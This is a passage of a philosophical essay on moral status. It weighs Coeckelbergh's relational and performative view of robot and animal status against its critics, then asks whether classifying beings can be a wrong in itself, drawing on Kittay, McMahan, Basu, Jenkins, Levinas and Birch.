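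A relationalist might object to the comparison with cholera. Bacteria make people ill whether or not anyone believes in them, so they can surprise a doctor with the wrong theory. It is not obvious that moral status ever has effects like this. This is a serious reason to doubt that moral status exists in the way bacteria do, but it applies to moral facts in general and does not depend on Coeckelbergh's conditions. It also doesn't show that people make moral status. To show that, a constructivist needs to explain how people could make it.

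### Status by declaration

Coeckelbergh's 2023 account draws on three writers. The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them. A groom who says "I take this woman to be my lawful wedded wife" at the right moment helps to make the marriage rather than reporting it. Austin called such utterances performative. He also distinguished what someone does in saying something, such as warning a skater that the ice is thin, from the effect of saying it, such as frightening the skater off the lake.

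John Searle used performative utterances to explain social institutions. A banknote buys bread only because people accept it as money, whereas a knife cuts because it is hard and sharp. Searle's formula for social facts like the banknote's value is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper from the right printing works (X) counts as twenty dollars (Y) in the United States (C). Once people accept this, the note carries rights and duties. Its value depends on their attitudes, yet a shopper who thinks it is worth fifty dollars is wrong. This account attracts relationalists, probably because it would let people create moral status together while any one of them could still be wrong about it.

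Coeckelbergh takes the idea of repetition from Judith Butler. Butler argued that people create gender by repeatedly acting in gendered ways, through gestures as well as words, and that these acts do not express an identity that was already there. Coeckelbergh thinks human rights work like this. A declaration that refugees have rights achieves little unless border guards, judges and neighbours keep acting on it.

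Moral status would then be another case of Searle's formula, in which robots of a certain type, for example, count as morally considerable in a particular society. Coeckelbergh offers a weak and a strong version of this view. The weak version describes how people establish moral status as a social fact, and it allows that an entity may have a moral status they have failed to acknowledge. Only on the strong version is moral status itself constructed, as nothing more than the social facts that people create by speaking and acting.

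Coeckelbergh doubts that anyone can stop at the weak version. A campaigner who insists that all humans really have rights, whatever their governments say, is also pressing people to respect those rights, so he concludes that her statement is a performance too, and that it is hard to keep performances out of morality. But a statement can press people to act and still be true or false, as when someone shouts "Fire!" and empties a theatre. Coeckelbergh also thinks that the anger in debates about robot rights would be puzzling if people were only trying to get the facts right. But people can get angry over facts when much depends on them, as when families fall out for years over whether a dying father meant to change his will.

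### Gorr's reply

In a 2024 reply to Coeckelbergh, Miriam Gorr points out that he never explains how saying "robots have moral status" could make it true. She tries to supply an explanation using Searle's account of declarations, which are utterances such as "You're fired" that make their own content true. Some declarations succeed because a convention already supports them, and others are attempts to set up something new. Gorr argues that neither kind can produce moral status.

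Where a convention already exists, Searle sets four conditions for a successful declaration:

1. There is an institution that goes beyond language.
2. The speaker has a special position in it.
3. By convention, certain sentences count as declarations there.
4. The speaker intends to make a declaration.

Gorr leaves open whether morality is an institution of this kind, but argues that it fails the second and third conditions. No one holds an office with the power to settle what has moral status. If a neighbour announces that toasters have it, nobody acquires a duty to toasters. Giving everyone the power would not help, because people would make contradictory declarations about almost everything. People also expect reasons in moral discussion, so no convention makes a bare announcement enough.

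Coeckelbergh's example is Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, which argued that animals matter because they can suffer and also changed how many readers thought about their food. Gorr answers that Singer persuaded his readers rather than declaring anything. R. G. Frey argued at about the same time that animals have no moral status, and he had as much authority as Singer to declare it. Singer had more influence because people found his reasons compelling. Searle's fourth condition requires an intention to declare, which Singer lacked if he only wanted to convince readers of something he believed. Gorr also doubts that people have collectively accepted the moral status of animals, since meat consumption is still rising.

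Human rights are a better example for Coeckelbergh. The United Nations General Assembly had the authority to adopt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and did so in 1948. But the preamble opens with "recognition of the inherent dignity" of all members of the human family. The delegates presented themselves as acknowledging a moral status that people already had. They did create a public standard for protecting it.

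The other kind of declaration does not rely on a convention. When children invent a game, one of them may say that the oak tree is home. This is only a proposal until the others go along with her, and then the tree becomes home. Perhaps people who say that robots have moral status are making the same kind of proposal to the rest of society.

Gorr replies that collective acceptance can arise without any proposal. Money and the family probably did not begin with a speech act. She cites Simon Blackburn, who thinks that conventions can be "slow growths", and notes that Coeckelbergh himself once wrote that people cannot simply declare who belongs to the moral community, because membership has to grow. Searle's defence is that something with the logical form of a declaration must happen even when nobody declares anything. Gorr finds this obscure, and true but trivial if it means only that people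 use language to think about their institutions. Searle's defence also neglects causes of recognition other than words, such as the discovery that an entity has a capacity nobody knew about.

This objection weakens the theory of speech acts more than the claim that people construct moral status. If a moral status developed slowly, without anyone declaring it, people would still have made it. Gorr also considers only a version of the view based on Searle. A version based on Butler might avoid the problem about authority, since no one needs to hold an office to take part in a practice that millions of people repeat. But then it would hardly matter that some of their acts are utterances, and the view would amount to Blackburn's account of slow growth.

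Gorr's last objection concerns disagreement. She imagines Don, whose community treats robots kindly and disapproves of anyone who doesn't, and Susan, whose community considers robots mere machines. If claims about moral status are declarations, Don can only tell Susan that his community has declared that robots have it. He has no reasons to offer her, because a declaration doesn't need any. Gorr compares them to two parents, one of whom declares that their baby's name is Mary and the other that it is Jane. The parents are testing their authority rather than debating. She thinks claims about moral status are more plausibly assertions. Anyone can make an assertion, and whoever makes one is committed to its truth and can support it with reasons.

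This is a much more believable account of how people argue about moral status. Coeckelbergh can accept some of it, since he often says only that such claims are *also* performances. A constructivist can also explain some disagreement. Don may be proposing that both communities start to treat robots as mattering, much as members of a club might argue about whether to admit women, and people can give reasons for proposals. But his reason cannot be that robots already matter, because in Susan's community they don't. He will have to cite something about the robots, or about the people who live with them, and a defender of the properties approach will say that this was the basis of the robots' moral status all along.

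Gorr has not shown that people find moral status either. Her argument concerns what speakers are doing when they ascribe it, and they may all be mistaken. For centuries people wrongly but sincerely asserted that witches made pacts with the devil, and gave reasons for believing it.

### A society that agrees about its slaves

Müller objects that if people's responses give things moral status, then anything can have it. He likes good pencils and expects other people to treat his with care. If feeling responsible for a thing gave it moral status, his pencils would have moral status, which he considers close to absurd. Requiring that he also want, on reflection, to feel responsible doesn't solve the problem, because he might want that about his pencils. The problem remains if a society of pencil-worshippers shares this attitude. They can fairly ask visitors to respect their pencils, but they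 cannot expect visitors to conclude that pencils have moral status. Similarly, red-haired women would still have moral status even if some society thought they had none.

On the strong performative view, if a society agrees that slaves have no moral status, a master who beats his slave to death does her no wrong. There may never have been such a society, because the slaves would hardly have agreed. But their objections count only if they are among the people whose acceptance creates social facts, and in this society nobody who has any say thinks they are. The view has the same implication if the slaves have grown up with slavery and accept it too.

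Coeckelbergh accepts that his view involves cultural relativism but denies that anything goes. He appeals to the sociologists Durkheim and Weber, who held that social facts constrain individuals. Just as nobody can opt out of a currency by deciding that banknotes are worthless, nobody in a society that has established human rights can decide for himself whether other people have them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh repeat this answer and add that only some statements about moral status make sense within a linguistic community.

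This deals with Müller's own pencils, since one man's fondness for pencils doesn't create a social fact, but it doesn't deal with the pencil-worshippers. It also makes the slave's position worse, because the social facts in her society allow the master to beat her, and they constrain the neighbour who would like to hide her. The point about what makes sense has the same drawback. Coeckelbergh observes that most people would ignore him if he claimed today that some humans have no moral status, but most people in the slave society would ignore an abolitionist too.

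Gunkel and Coeckelbergh prefer to call their position pluralism. They cite Charles Ess, who describes pluralism as shared norms that cultures interpret and apply differently, and Robert Scott, for whom relativism means that people have to establish standards cooperatively and keep renewing them. Either idea could be used to condemn a slave society, the first because it broke a shared norm and the second because the slaves had no part in establishing its standards. But then the shared norm, or the requirement of cooperation, applies to a society whose members do not accept it, and others owe the slave something before anyone there has ascribed any moral status to her. Coeckelbergh's remarks that some constructions of moral status are better than others and that categorising can be "an act of violence" lead to the same result. The slave society's construction is surely one of the worse ones,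 judged by a standard that its members did not construct.

A constructivist could appeal instead to a hypothetical agreement. Contractualists derive rights from what reasonable people would agree to. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, explains that one can treat the contract in Hobbes's theory as a thought experiment. If people had to choose rules without knowing whether they would be masters or slaves, they would presumably reject slavery. On a theory like this, moral status depends in a sense on agreement. But because the agreement is hypothetical, a slave has moral status even if no living person ascribes it to her, which the construction claim denies.

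The weak performative view gives the right answer about the slave. She has no status as a matter of social fact, but she may still have a moral status that her society fails to acknowledge. Coeckelbergh also considers an agnostic position, on which there may be moral truths that humans cannot know. This is less satisfactory, because an agnostic can say only that the slave society might be mistaken.

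Relationalists can fairly point out that defenders of slavery also appealed to properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that people have often used hierarchies of reason or consciousness to justify abuse, and Aristotle's defence of slavery supports them. But a critic of Aristotle can say that he was wrong about what slaves could do, and wrong to think that a poor deliberator may be enslaved. On the strong performative view, his mistake about slaves' abilities would not have affected anyone's moral status, and his belief that poor deliberators may be enslaved would not have been a mistake in a society that agreed with him.

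### Do the properties come back?

If people make moral status by relating to things, something has to explain why they relate to some things and not to others. Care home residents grow fond of the robot seal, which is furry and responds to touch, but not of the hoist that lifts them out of bed. Sætra argues that relationalism is therefore an indirect properties approach, because how people relate to an entity depends on its properties. Abootaleb Safdari makes a similar complaint about Coeckelbergh, whose relationalism he calls "superficial". Sven Nyholm grants Gunkel that people probably don't start with neutral facts about others and then work out how to treat them. But he still thinks that properties, especially mental ones, help determine which treatment is appropriate.

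Sætra's objection is about causes, and relationalists can accept it. They can say that the seal's fur and movements cause the residents' affection, and that the affection gives the seal its moral status. Similarly, people once chose gold for coins partly because it doesn't rust, but a coin's value as money still depended on their accepting it. Nyholm's objection is about justification and is harder to answer. Someone might respond warmly to the seal and coldly to a patient who cannot move or speak. A theory of moral status ought to let us say that these responses do not fit what the seal and the patient are like.

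Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without properties. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, Coeckelbergh had already proposed replacing certainty about an entity's real features with experience of its features as they appear within a relationship. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject the idea that properties come first, so they reverse Sætra's charge and call the properties approach a camouflaged form of relationalism.

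People surely do read properties into things they already care about. Someone who becomes fond of a robot dog may start to think that it misses her. But Gunkel and Coeckelbergh present this as how people always proceed, even though they also call for empirical studies of how people decide who matters. Some of the history of research on pain fits their account badly. The surgeons who denied that babies feel pain surely thought that babies mattered. Cooks had long boiled crabs alive without much concern, yet researchers found that crabs have nociceptors. A relationalist could reply that these researchers must have cared about crabs to study them. Perhaps some did, but caring about crabs did not determine what the experiments would show.

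Even when people respond to an entity first and look for its properties later, the properties may still be what justifies the response. A doctor may suspect appendicitis before she orders a scan. Her suspicion explains why she ordered it, but only an inflamed appendix justifies the operation, and the scan may show that the appendix isn't inflamed.

Mistakes are also hard to explain on the relational account. Suppose a hotel guest hears a baby crying in the next room, goes to help, and finds a recording. She would think that there had never been a baby who needed help, not that something had just lost its moral status because her relation to it had changed. If she instead found a real baby that all the other guests had taken for a recording, she would think that the baby had needed help all along.

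Sætra also objects that relationalism, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh present as a way to avoid human-centred bias, is more human-centred than its defenders admit. If an animal or a robot has moral status because of how humans relate to it, then human perceptions and values still determine which entities matter. This makes it hard to explain why an octopus matters if it lives in a deep-sea trench where no human will ever see it. Relationalists could say that fishing and pollution connect people to almost everything in the sea, but those connections extend to the pebble beside the octopus as well, so they cannot explain why the octopus matters and the pebble doesn't. The obvious explanation is that the octopus can suffer.

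### Recognition without construction

Coeckelbergh's conditions are more convincing as an explanation of how people come to *recognise* moral status. He thinks people's moral thinking about robots will change only if their language, technology and social life also change, and that no philosopher can bring this about by argument alone. Historians and sociologists could test this idea on past changes in attitudes to animals or slaves. He is also right that repetition matters, since a law that protects crabs does little for them if nobody enforces it.

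Someone can accept all this and still hold that moral status exists before anyone recognises it. Coeckelbergh allows this combination but suspects that it is unstable, because nobody has direct access to the moral status that is supposedly there. The history of cholera suggests that the combination is stable. A historian might explain how doctors came to accept that water carried the disease by discussing maps, microscopes and professional rivalries, without supposing that the doctors created the bacterium. She could likewise explain how a society came to recognise that slavery was wrong without supposing that its recognition made slavery wrong.

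People do make some kinds of status. Müller accepts that a pencil, a teddy bear or a football flag can deserve consideration because someone cares about it, and he calls this derived moral status. A robot seal can have it too. Suppose a resident of one care home talks to her seal every evening, while an identical seal lies forgotten in a cupboard at another home. It would be wrong for the staff of the first home to throw the seal away, but not for the staff of the second. The homes treat identical seals as having different statuses, and neither is making a mistake. The construction claim needs examples like this, but here the staff would be wronging the resident. The seal does not matter for its own sake, so it has no moral status in the strict sense.

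Slaves had a derived status as well. Under Roman law, an owner could recover the value of a slave whom someone else had wrongfully killed, and the same rule covered his cattle. Lawmakers created this protection and could have abolished it. It gave the slave no claim of her own and did not protect her from her owner.

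## Can classifying someone or something be a wrong in itself?

Suppose a Roman slave had a gentle owner and lived to old age without being beaten. She was still legally property, and her owner could have sold her children at any time. Most people today would say that the Romans wronged her anyway. The claim that classifying someone or something can be a wrong in itself generalises from cases like hers, in which the classification seems to be a wrong whatever its consequences.

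But the slave's case combines several possible wrongs. Her owner had power over her, her neighbours probably despised her, and all of them may have held false beliefs about what she could do. A better place to start is a dispute about philosophers who had no power over the people they classified and wished them no harm.

### Disabled people as test cases

Philosophers who defend animals often use the argument from marginal cases. The "marginal" cases are human beings who lack the mental capacities that people usually cite to explain why humans matter more than animals. The argument runs roughly as follows:

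1. People justify killing animals for human benefit by saying that animals lack some capacity, such as self-consciousness or the ability to act for reasons.
2. Some human beings lack this capacity too.
3. It would be wrong to kill those human beings for the benefit of others.
4. So lacking the capacity does not by itself justify killing animals.

Babies and people with advanced dementia are poor examples for premise 2, because babies will probably become self-conscious and people with dementia used to be. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, explains that philosophers therefore turned to people who have never had capacities like self-consciousness and never will. He observes that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult. But nobody would suggest killing a human being with the same capacities as the chimpanzee, even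 to save several others.

Anyone who wants to keep killing chimpanzees can avoid the conclusion by rejecting premise 3, and some defenders of animals have questioned whether all human beings have equal status. Singer and McMahan both spoke at a conference on cognitive disability in New York in September 2008. According to a participant's account, Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), McMahan argued that people who think killing a human is worse than killing a squirrel, and who do not believe in souls, should accept that killing someone with severe cognitive impairments is, other things being equal, less wrong than killing anyone else in the room. Singer suggested that a rational alien attending in disguise would have more in common with him than a severely cognitively disabled person would.

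The philosopher Eva Kittay debated Singer about these matters that year. Her daughter Sesha cannot speak and has epilepsy and very significant cognitive disabilities. Kittay thinks that using people like Sesha as test cases wrongs them for several reasons.

One is that the comparison with animals may make no sense. Asked whether there are humans with the cognition of a nonhuman animal, she wrote, "I do not know what that means." McMahan tries to explain the comparison in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*. A newly conscious fetus has less mental capacity than an adult chimpanzee, and a few years later the child has more, so at some stage the two must be broadly comparable. If an injury or a genetic defect stopped the brain's development at seven months of pregnancy, the resulting person would never understand a word or work out how to get something they wanted, while chimpanzees can do both to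 some extent.

This establishes that such people could exist, but not which actual people they are. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* argues that philosophers ignore the criteria doctors use for diagnosis, and quotes McMahan's description of severely cognitively disabled people as "almost entirely unresponsive to their environment and to other people". McMahan's later, narrower definition covers only people whose capacities and potential are no higher than a chimpanzee's, and he allows that someone who appreciates music may fall outside it. In the University of Oregon's transcript from the conference, *Peter Singer on parental rights, cognitive disability, and Ashley X*, Singer likewise says that he is not talking about people with Down's syndrome.

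A mother who reads that her responsive daughter is unresponsive has good reason to object to the false description, which a more careful philosopher could correct. Kittay would object even to an accurate comparison with animals, partly because of the history of such comparisons. Crary, who sides with Kittay, describes how the Nazis used them to justify murdering 200,000 psychiatric patients. According to Crary, Singer typically replies that his own thinking is free of such politics and that he sees nothing degrading in the comparison because he believes animals' lives matter. Kittay answers that "it makes little difference that the speaker evinces a great fondness for pigs".

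Kittay is right about this, since someone who loves monkeys would still insult a Black footballer by comparing him to one. But the insult depends on who makes the comparison, who it is about and the history behind it. Crary mentions the disability scholar Sunaura Taylor, who grew up with people comparing her to animals and has since tried to reclaim the comparison. If the comparison wronged disabled people no matter who made it, Taylor would be wronging them too, which is hard to believe. So this part of Kittay's complaint is about public speech. A psychologist would not insult anyone by recording the same capacities in a private notebook.

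### The demand for proof

Kittay also objects to having to prove that her daughter Sesha matters. Singer challenged her to say which of Sesha's capacities give her the same importance as other people, and Kittay thinks anyone who looks to capacities for the answer is looking "in the wrong place". *The personal is philosophical is political* (Kittay, 2009) starts from the relationship between mother and child, which she argues is the same whether or not the child has the usual capacities. She argues that people who recognise this relationship must grant that the child is a person in the moral sense, and that people with no tie to the child must then grant it too.

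The demand for proof is understandably offensive. Suppose a university holds a debate on whether women should keep the vote. Even if every speaker says yes, the women in the audience have a complaint, because nobody is debating whether men should keep theirs.

McMahan accepts that his questions can be painful, especially for relatives, and that they carry a real danger of worsening the treatment of people who have already suffered much neglect and cruelty. Someone at the conference asked him what his work could achieve except to promote an "ethics of exclusion". He answers that the philosophers who introduced these comparisons took the equal status of disabled people as given and used it to criticise the treatment of animals. He also argues that those who campaign for cognitively disabled people ought, as a matter of integrity, to become vegetarians, since Americans kill billions of animals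 a year for what he considers a trivial gain in pleasure from eating meat. Many of these campaigners also support abortion late in pregnancy. If mental capacity has no bearing on status, they have trouble explaining why a conscious fetus may be killed, and abortion starts to look like a very successful case of exclusion.

This is a good answer about motives and a fair challenge to people who oppose one exclusion while benefiting from another. It is less convincing as a defence of McMahan, because he does not treat the fixed point as settled. In his view, human beings have a higher status than squirrels because of their higher mental capacities, which leaves the status of people without those capacities in doubt. Singer's later reply, in a printed exchange with Crary and Kittay, is blunter. He grants that his views "may operate to the disadvantage of cognitively disabled humans" and points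 to the suffering of a trillion or more vertebrates each year. Crary considers this beside the point, since she also defends animals and thinks she can do so without ranking anyone lower. Still, if Singer is right that the comparison helps animals, that benefit has to count for something, even if it does not cancel the insult.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics find the comparisons unnecessary as well as offensive. We don't need them to show that animals have some moral status, since it is enough to imagine someone beating an ownerless bird to death. The comparisons matter more for the stronger claim that beings with similar capacities have similar status. A philosopher could try to defend that claim with imaginary humans, who cannot feel insulted, but readers have firmer convictions about real ones.

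Those convictions are a large part of the disagreement. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, some philosophers, including Kittay, think no argument should persuade anyone to give up the belief that painful experiments on people who cannot consent are terribly wrong. McMahan thinks such beliefs need scrutiny when they conflict with other beliefs, and Singer gives them no special weight. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* recommends discussing the convictions themselves instead of trying to prove one side right.

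McMahan's 2009 paper also lets other readers imagine being the test case. He describes "supra-persons", genetically enhanced beings whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed a chimpanzee's. Suppose killing one innocent human being were permissible if nothing else would save a thousand others. McMahan finds it plausible that killing a supra-person might require saving eleven hundred people, or two thousand. Now suppose supra-persons hold a conference on this question and invite a few of us. They are courteous and mean no harm. We would probably want to hear the arguments and also feel insulted. But if supra-persons do matter more, they have told us an unwelcome truth, and it is not clear that they have wronged us by believing it.

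### Beliefs that wrong

Rima Basu thinks a belief can wrong the person it is about. On her account, such a wrong meets three conditions:

1. The belief wrongs a particular person, so that someone has a complaint.
2. The belief itself does this, apart from anything the believer goes on to do.
3. The belief wrongs the person because of what it says about them.

One example is the waiter who assumes a diner will tip badly because of the diner's race. In another, which Basu wrote with Mark Schroeder, a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception where a guest spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells the wine and concludes that he has been drinking.

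Basu's explanation is that people reasonably care what others think of them as well as what others do. Friendship and trust consist partly of beliefs. She also thinks it objectionable to relate to people only as things to predict, as an astronomer relates to a planet. She and Schroeder suggest that a believer needs more evidence when a belief risks wronging someone. This resembles Rudner's argument about lethal drugs and belt buckles, except that here the mistake that does the wrong is the belief itself.

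The husband surely feels let down. But suppose his wife had asked him first and listened carefully to his answer, but still could not believe him after years of false denials. He may be just as hurt, and she believes the same thing about him, but his complaint is much weaker. Much of the original complaint was therefore about how quickly she reached her conclusion, which does not fit the third condition well.

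A racist belief is a better case. A hermit might find a stranger's photograph in the woods, decide from the colour of her skin that she must be stupid, and forget about her by evening. Nothing he does will affect her. Some people think he has wronged her, and others think he has only shown what he is like. The second view seems at least as natural. His contempt is a fault even if she has no complaint against him, and the example gives no way to remove the contempt while keeping the belief.

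Basu's account also fits McMahan's work less well than Kittay might hope. McMahan tries not to guess what Sesha is like from a stereotype. He coined the phrase "radically cognitively limited" to avoid words such as "impaired" and "deficient", which measure people against a norm for their species. If he wrongs anyone, he does so by what he concludes about their moral standing. Someone who thinks his conclusion may be true will find it hard to accept that he wrongs people by believing it.

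### Being made a member of a kind

Katharine Jenkins's account has nothing to do with private beliefs. She uses the term "ontic injustice" for a wrong that someone suffers by being socially made a member of a certain kind. It requires the following:

1. A society makes an individual a member of a social kind, such as wives or slaves.
2. Being a member consists at least partly in being subject to certain constraints and enablements, that is, limits on what members can do and opportunities open to them.
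3. Those constraints and enablements wrong the individual.

Jenkins's main example is marriage. Until 1991, English courts held that a husband could not, in general, be guilty of raping his wife. A woman who married therefore lost the legal power to refuse sex with her husband, even if he would never have forced her. On Jenkins's account, she suffered an injustice when she married, regardless of what he did later.

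One could reply that the rule wronged her and the category did not, since Parliament could have kept the word "wife" and changed the rule, roughly as the courts did in 1991. Jenkins can agree that a different rule would have removed the injustice. But under the old law, the disadvantage was part of being a wife, rather than something judges attached to a neutral fact. The slave with the gentle owner is in a similar position. Living at someone else's mercy may already be a harm, but she would suffer it even if nobody mistreated her.

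This is the best version, for human beings, of the claim that classifying can be a wrong in itself, and it explains why it matters who does the classifying. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed officials to sterilise people in state institutions whom they judged to be feeble-minded. Doctors then sterilised Carrie Buck, a young woman who was probably not intellectually disabled. Anyone in the same institution with the same label was liable to sterilisation, even if the doctors never operated on them. By applying the label, officials made people members of a kind in Jenkins's sense, whereas a philosopher who sorts human beings by mental capacity in a journal does so only if a legislature or a hospital adopts the categories.

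Jenkins's third condition also presupposes that the individual has a moral claim that the constraints violate. An English wife had a moral right to refuse sex whatever the courts held, so Jenkins's account fits badly with the strong performative view that societies create moral status.

### Beings that cannot know

A pig on a farm does not know that anyone has classified it as livestock, but ignorance alone does not prevent a wrong. If a man's friends mock him whenever he leaves the room, they wrong him even if he never finds out. Similarly, the wife in Jenkins's example may never have heard of the rule.

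Basu's account has a different problem with pigs. She explains the wrong by saying that people care what others believe about them. The mocked man would mind if he knew. A pig would mind a kick, but nothing anyone told it about its owner's opinions would trouble it. A farmer who mistakenly believes that piglets feel no pain wrongs them when he castrates them without an anaesthetic. But if he believed the same thing and kept no pigs, it is hard to see how he would wrong them.

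The explanation also excludes some human beings, since newborn babies and some of the people in McMahan's category don't care about other people's opinions. Basu could say that even so, we owe them a certain regard simply because they are human. But then the wrong no longer depends on whether the one being classified cares what others think, and a defender of pigs will ask why we don't owe pigs the same regard.

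Jenkins's account extends to animals more easily, because none of her conditions mentions awareness. "Livestock" is a social kind, and belonging to it consists largely in what an owner may do to the animal. If pigs have a moral claim against being killed for meat, classifying them as livestock exposes them to a wrong, much as slavery exposed people to one. That claim has to rest on something other than the classification, such as pigs' capacity to suffer, because farmers also own tractors and nobody thinks that owning a tractor wrongs it.

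Even for pigs, whether classifying them is wrong seems to depend more on harm, or the risk of it, than it does for people. Suppose a pig escapes from a lorry and a kind family keeps it in their orchard until it dies of old age, though it is still livestock in law. It is hard to say what the pig has missed by being classified this way, whereas the slave with the gentle owner had to live as someone who could never say no, and she knew it.

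### The encounter before the category

Basu and Jenkins both assume that we can identify who has a claim before asking whether a belief or a social kind violates it. The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas thought this order was wrong. He held that the ethical relationship with another, which he called "a foundation and not a superstructure", comes before any knowledge of what the other is.

Levinas's central idea is the "face" of the other, by which he meant something like the presence of another being who interrupts a person's preoccupation with herself and calls for a response. Suppose a passenger on a train sees the stranger opposite start to cry. She finds that she has to respond before she has established that he is rational or sentient, and even looking out of the window is a response. If she insisted on classifying him first, she would be treating him as one more example of something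 she already understood.

Levinas had human beings in mind, and was unsure whether a snake could have a face. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that nothing in his account of the encounter excludes other animals. They follow Matthew Calarco, who reasons that if nobody knows where the face begins and ends, people must allow that anything might take one on. They also worry that their own question, whether an animal "has" a face, turns the face into another property to look for, so they ask instead under what conditions an animal can come to face someone.

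Jacques Derrida criticised Levinas for leaving animals more or less where Descartes had left them, as machines that cannot respond. He objected more broadly to the phrase "the animal", which puts gorillas, oysters and bees into a single class that excludes human beings. A gorilla is far more like a human being than like an oyster. Apart from what they also share with us, the members of the class have in common only that they are not human. Derrida thought people who use the phrase give themselves the right to draw this line. He coined the word *animot*, which sounds like the French plural *animaux* ("animals") and contains *mot* ("word"), to remind readers that the class is a product of language.

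Derrida is right that the category "animal" is crude, but people use many crude categories without wronging anyone. "Foreign national" covers everyone except the citizens of one country, and a border official does not wrong anyone just by using it. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act uses almost exactly the category Derrida disliked in order to make ministers take animals' welfare seriously. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel accept Derrida's objection but still use the word "animals" throughout their paper because it is common usage, which would be odd if each use were a wrong.

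### Abstraction and violation

Coeckelbergh goes further than Derrida when he writes that the term "animal" is an abstraction "and hence violation". He reasons that an animal is what it is through its relations, such as its place in an ecosystem and its history with other animals. Someone who defines its moral standing apart from these relations replaces the animal with an abstract "entity" that has "properties".

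He moves from abstraction to violation without giving the argument this step needs. Every general word leaves something out. When a paramedic shouts that a man has had a cardiac arrest, she rightly ignores his marriage, his sense of humour and his relationship with his dog. If leaving things out were enough for a violation, then "child", "friend" and "other" would also violate those they describe, and we could not use the charge to distinguish "animal" from "vermin".

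Coeckelbergh recognises part of the difficulty, warning that a philosopher who simply replaces properties with relations will turn "relations" into another abstraction. An official could fill in a form about a dog's relations with its owner, its neighbours and the local park as impersonally as she could record its intelligence. The dog would then be, in his words, "abstracted and violated once again". He therefore turns from relations among entities to particular encounters and to the relation between the person who ascribes moral status and the being who receives it.

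The same problem can arise there. "Encounter" and "the being in front of me" are general terms, and anyone who writes a philosophy of encounters has to use them. So either abstraction is not a violation in itself, or we can avoid wrongdoing only by saying nothing. Coeckelbergh's more modest claim elsewhere in the paper, that categorising is an act of violence in situations where doubt is out of place, is much easier to accept. If a man is drowning and someone on the bank stops to ask whether he is a citizen, she wrongs him by asking, however quickly she gets the answer and jumps in.

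### Responding to something unknown

If categories can get in the way like this, one might hope to respond to a being without categorizing it, and people sometimes come close to doing so. Rescuers who hear faint scratching under the rubble after an earthquake start to dig before they know whether it is a child, a cat or a loose cable moving in the wind. It would be wrong of them to wait until they found out.

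But they dig because the noise might come from somebody alive. If they knew it was a cable, they would dig elsewhere, so they rely on at least one rough distinction. Once they reach whoever is there, they need many more. A child needs water and a stretcher, while a frightened cat has to be handled with thick gloves. People who put out milk for hedgehogs mean well, but they don't know enough about that kind of animal to realize it can't digest milk properly.

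Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's dispute with the Polish philosopher Michał Piekarski shows how much of this a follower of Levinas can accept. Piekarski shares their dislike of the properties approach, but he complains that they start with a philosophical question about what makes it possible for anything to count morally, then slide into one that sounds empirical, about whether a particular animal has a face. In his view, human ethics is an ethics for beings who speak, and we would see a duck very differently if it begged a hunter in words to spare it. Since animals will never do this, he bases concern for them on people's commitment to themselves. He thinks someone respects an animal because she wants to be a good person, regardless of who or what the other is.

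Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2016), in *Response to "The Problem of the Question About Animal Ethics"*, deny that they changed the question. They say they are studying how animals come to appear to people. They use "language" to mean the power to name other beings, which brings a named dog closer and keeps a nameless pig at a distance. They accuse Piekarski of making speech the essence of humanity. They also think he starts in the wrong place, because a person who cares for others to be good is still chiefly concerned with herself. But they agree with him that it does not matter who or what the other is. They write that the moral commitment always comes before any decision about what the other is.

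They have the stronger argument about motives. A visitor who sits with a dying man because she wants to be a kind person makes his death partly about herself. But if people decide what the other is after committing to them, they are still classifying, and this need not wrong anyone. On this reading, Levinas holds that people must not make their concern wait for a classification. The rescuers follow this rule, unlike the woman on the riverbank.

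The rule works only where there is some sign that somebody might be present. Nobody encounters the shrimps in a trawler's net one at a time, and millions of them die without interrupting anyone's self-absorption. For shrimps, people depend on categories and on evidence about nerves and behaviour. The British government would probably still not have recognised decapods as sentient if it had waited for them to show it a face.

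### Giving up the search for a criterion

Environmental philosophers had their own version of this debate. In 1978 Kenneth Goodpaster asked what would complete the following formula, where A is any rational moral agent:

**For all A, X deserves moral consideration from A if and only if X …**

His own answer was that X must be alive. He separated whether X deserves consideration from how much X matters, which he called moral significance. On his view, an oak tree deserves some consideration, though a person may matter far more.

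Thomas Birch (not the Jonathan Birch who led the review of crabs and octopuses) argued in 1993 that philosophers should stop trying to complete the formula. He gave four reasons:

1. The search presupposes that the Western project of dominating the planet is legitimate.
2. Philosophers cannot investigate what deserves consideration without already giving everything consideration in a basic sense.
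3. The history of the question suggests that people should keep it open.
4. Obligation originates in experience, and this experience requires people to approach others of every sort without a criterion fixed in advance.

The point about domination comes closest to showing that classifying is a wrong in itself, because Birch thought that whoever sets a criterion exercises power over those who fail it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel borrow his phrase "imperial power mongering" for the practice of valuing others only as far as they are like us. Many people have drawn moral boundaries to exploit those outside them, but others have used a criterion against the powerful, as Singer did when he asked factory farmers to explain why a pig's suffering did not count.

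In the claim about method, Birch uses "consideration" in an unusually weak sense. A customs officer who opens every suitcase has considered each one without conceding that any of them matters. Birch accepts this, and says that considering something is separate from valuing it. If so, we can consider everything and still conclude that many things deserve no consideration in Goodpaster's sense.

The appeal to history is stronger. People have often been sure that slaves, women or animals counted for little or nothing, and later generations have been ashamed of this. Anyone who now has a final list of which entities count should worry that it is wrong. But people have also withdrawn concern from things, such as statues they once believed could take offence, and they do not seem to have wronged the statues. History therefore supports checking the boundary regularly, but it does not settle where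 the boundary should be.

The appeal to experience faces the same difficulty as Levinas's account. An encounter may create an obligation before the person has any theory about it, but people also feel obligations they don't have and fail to feel some that they do.

### The child and the worm

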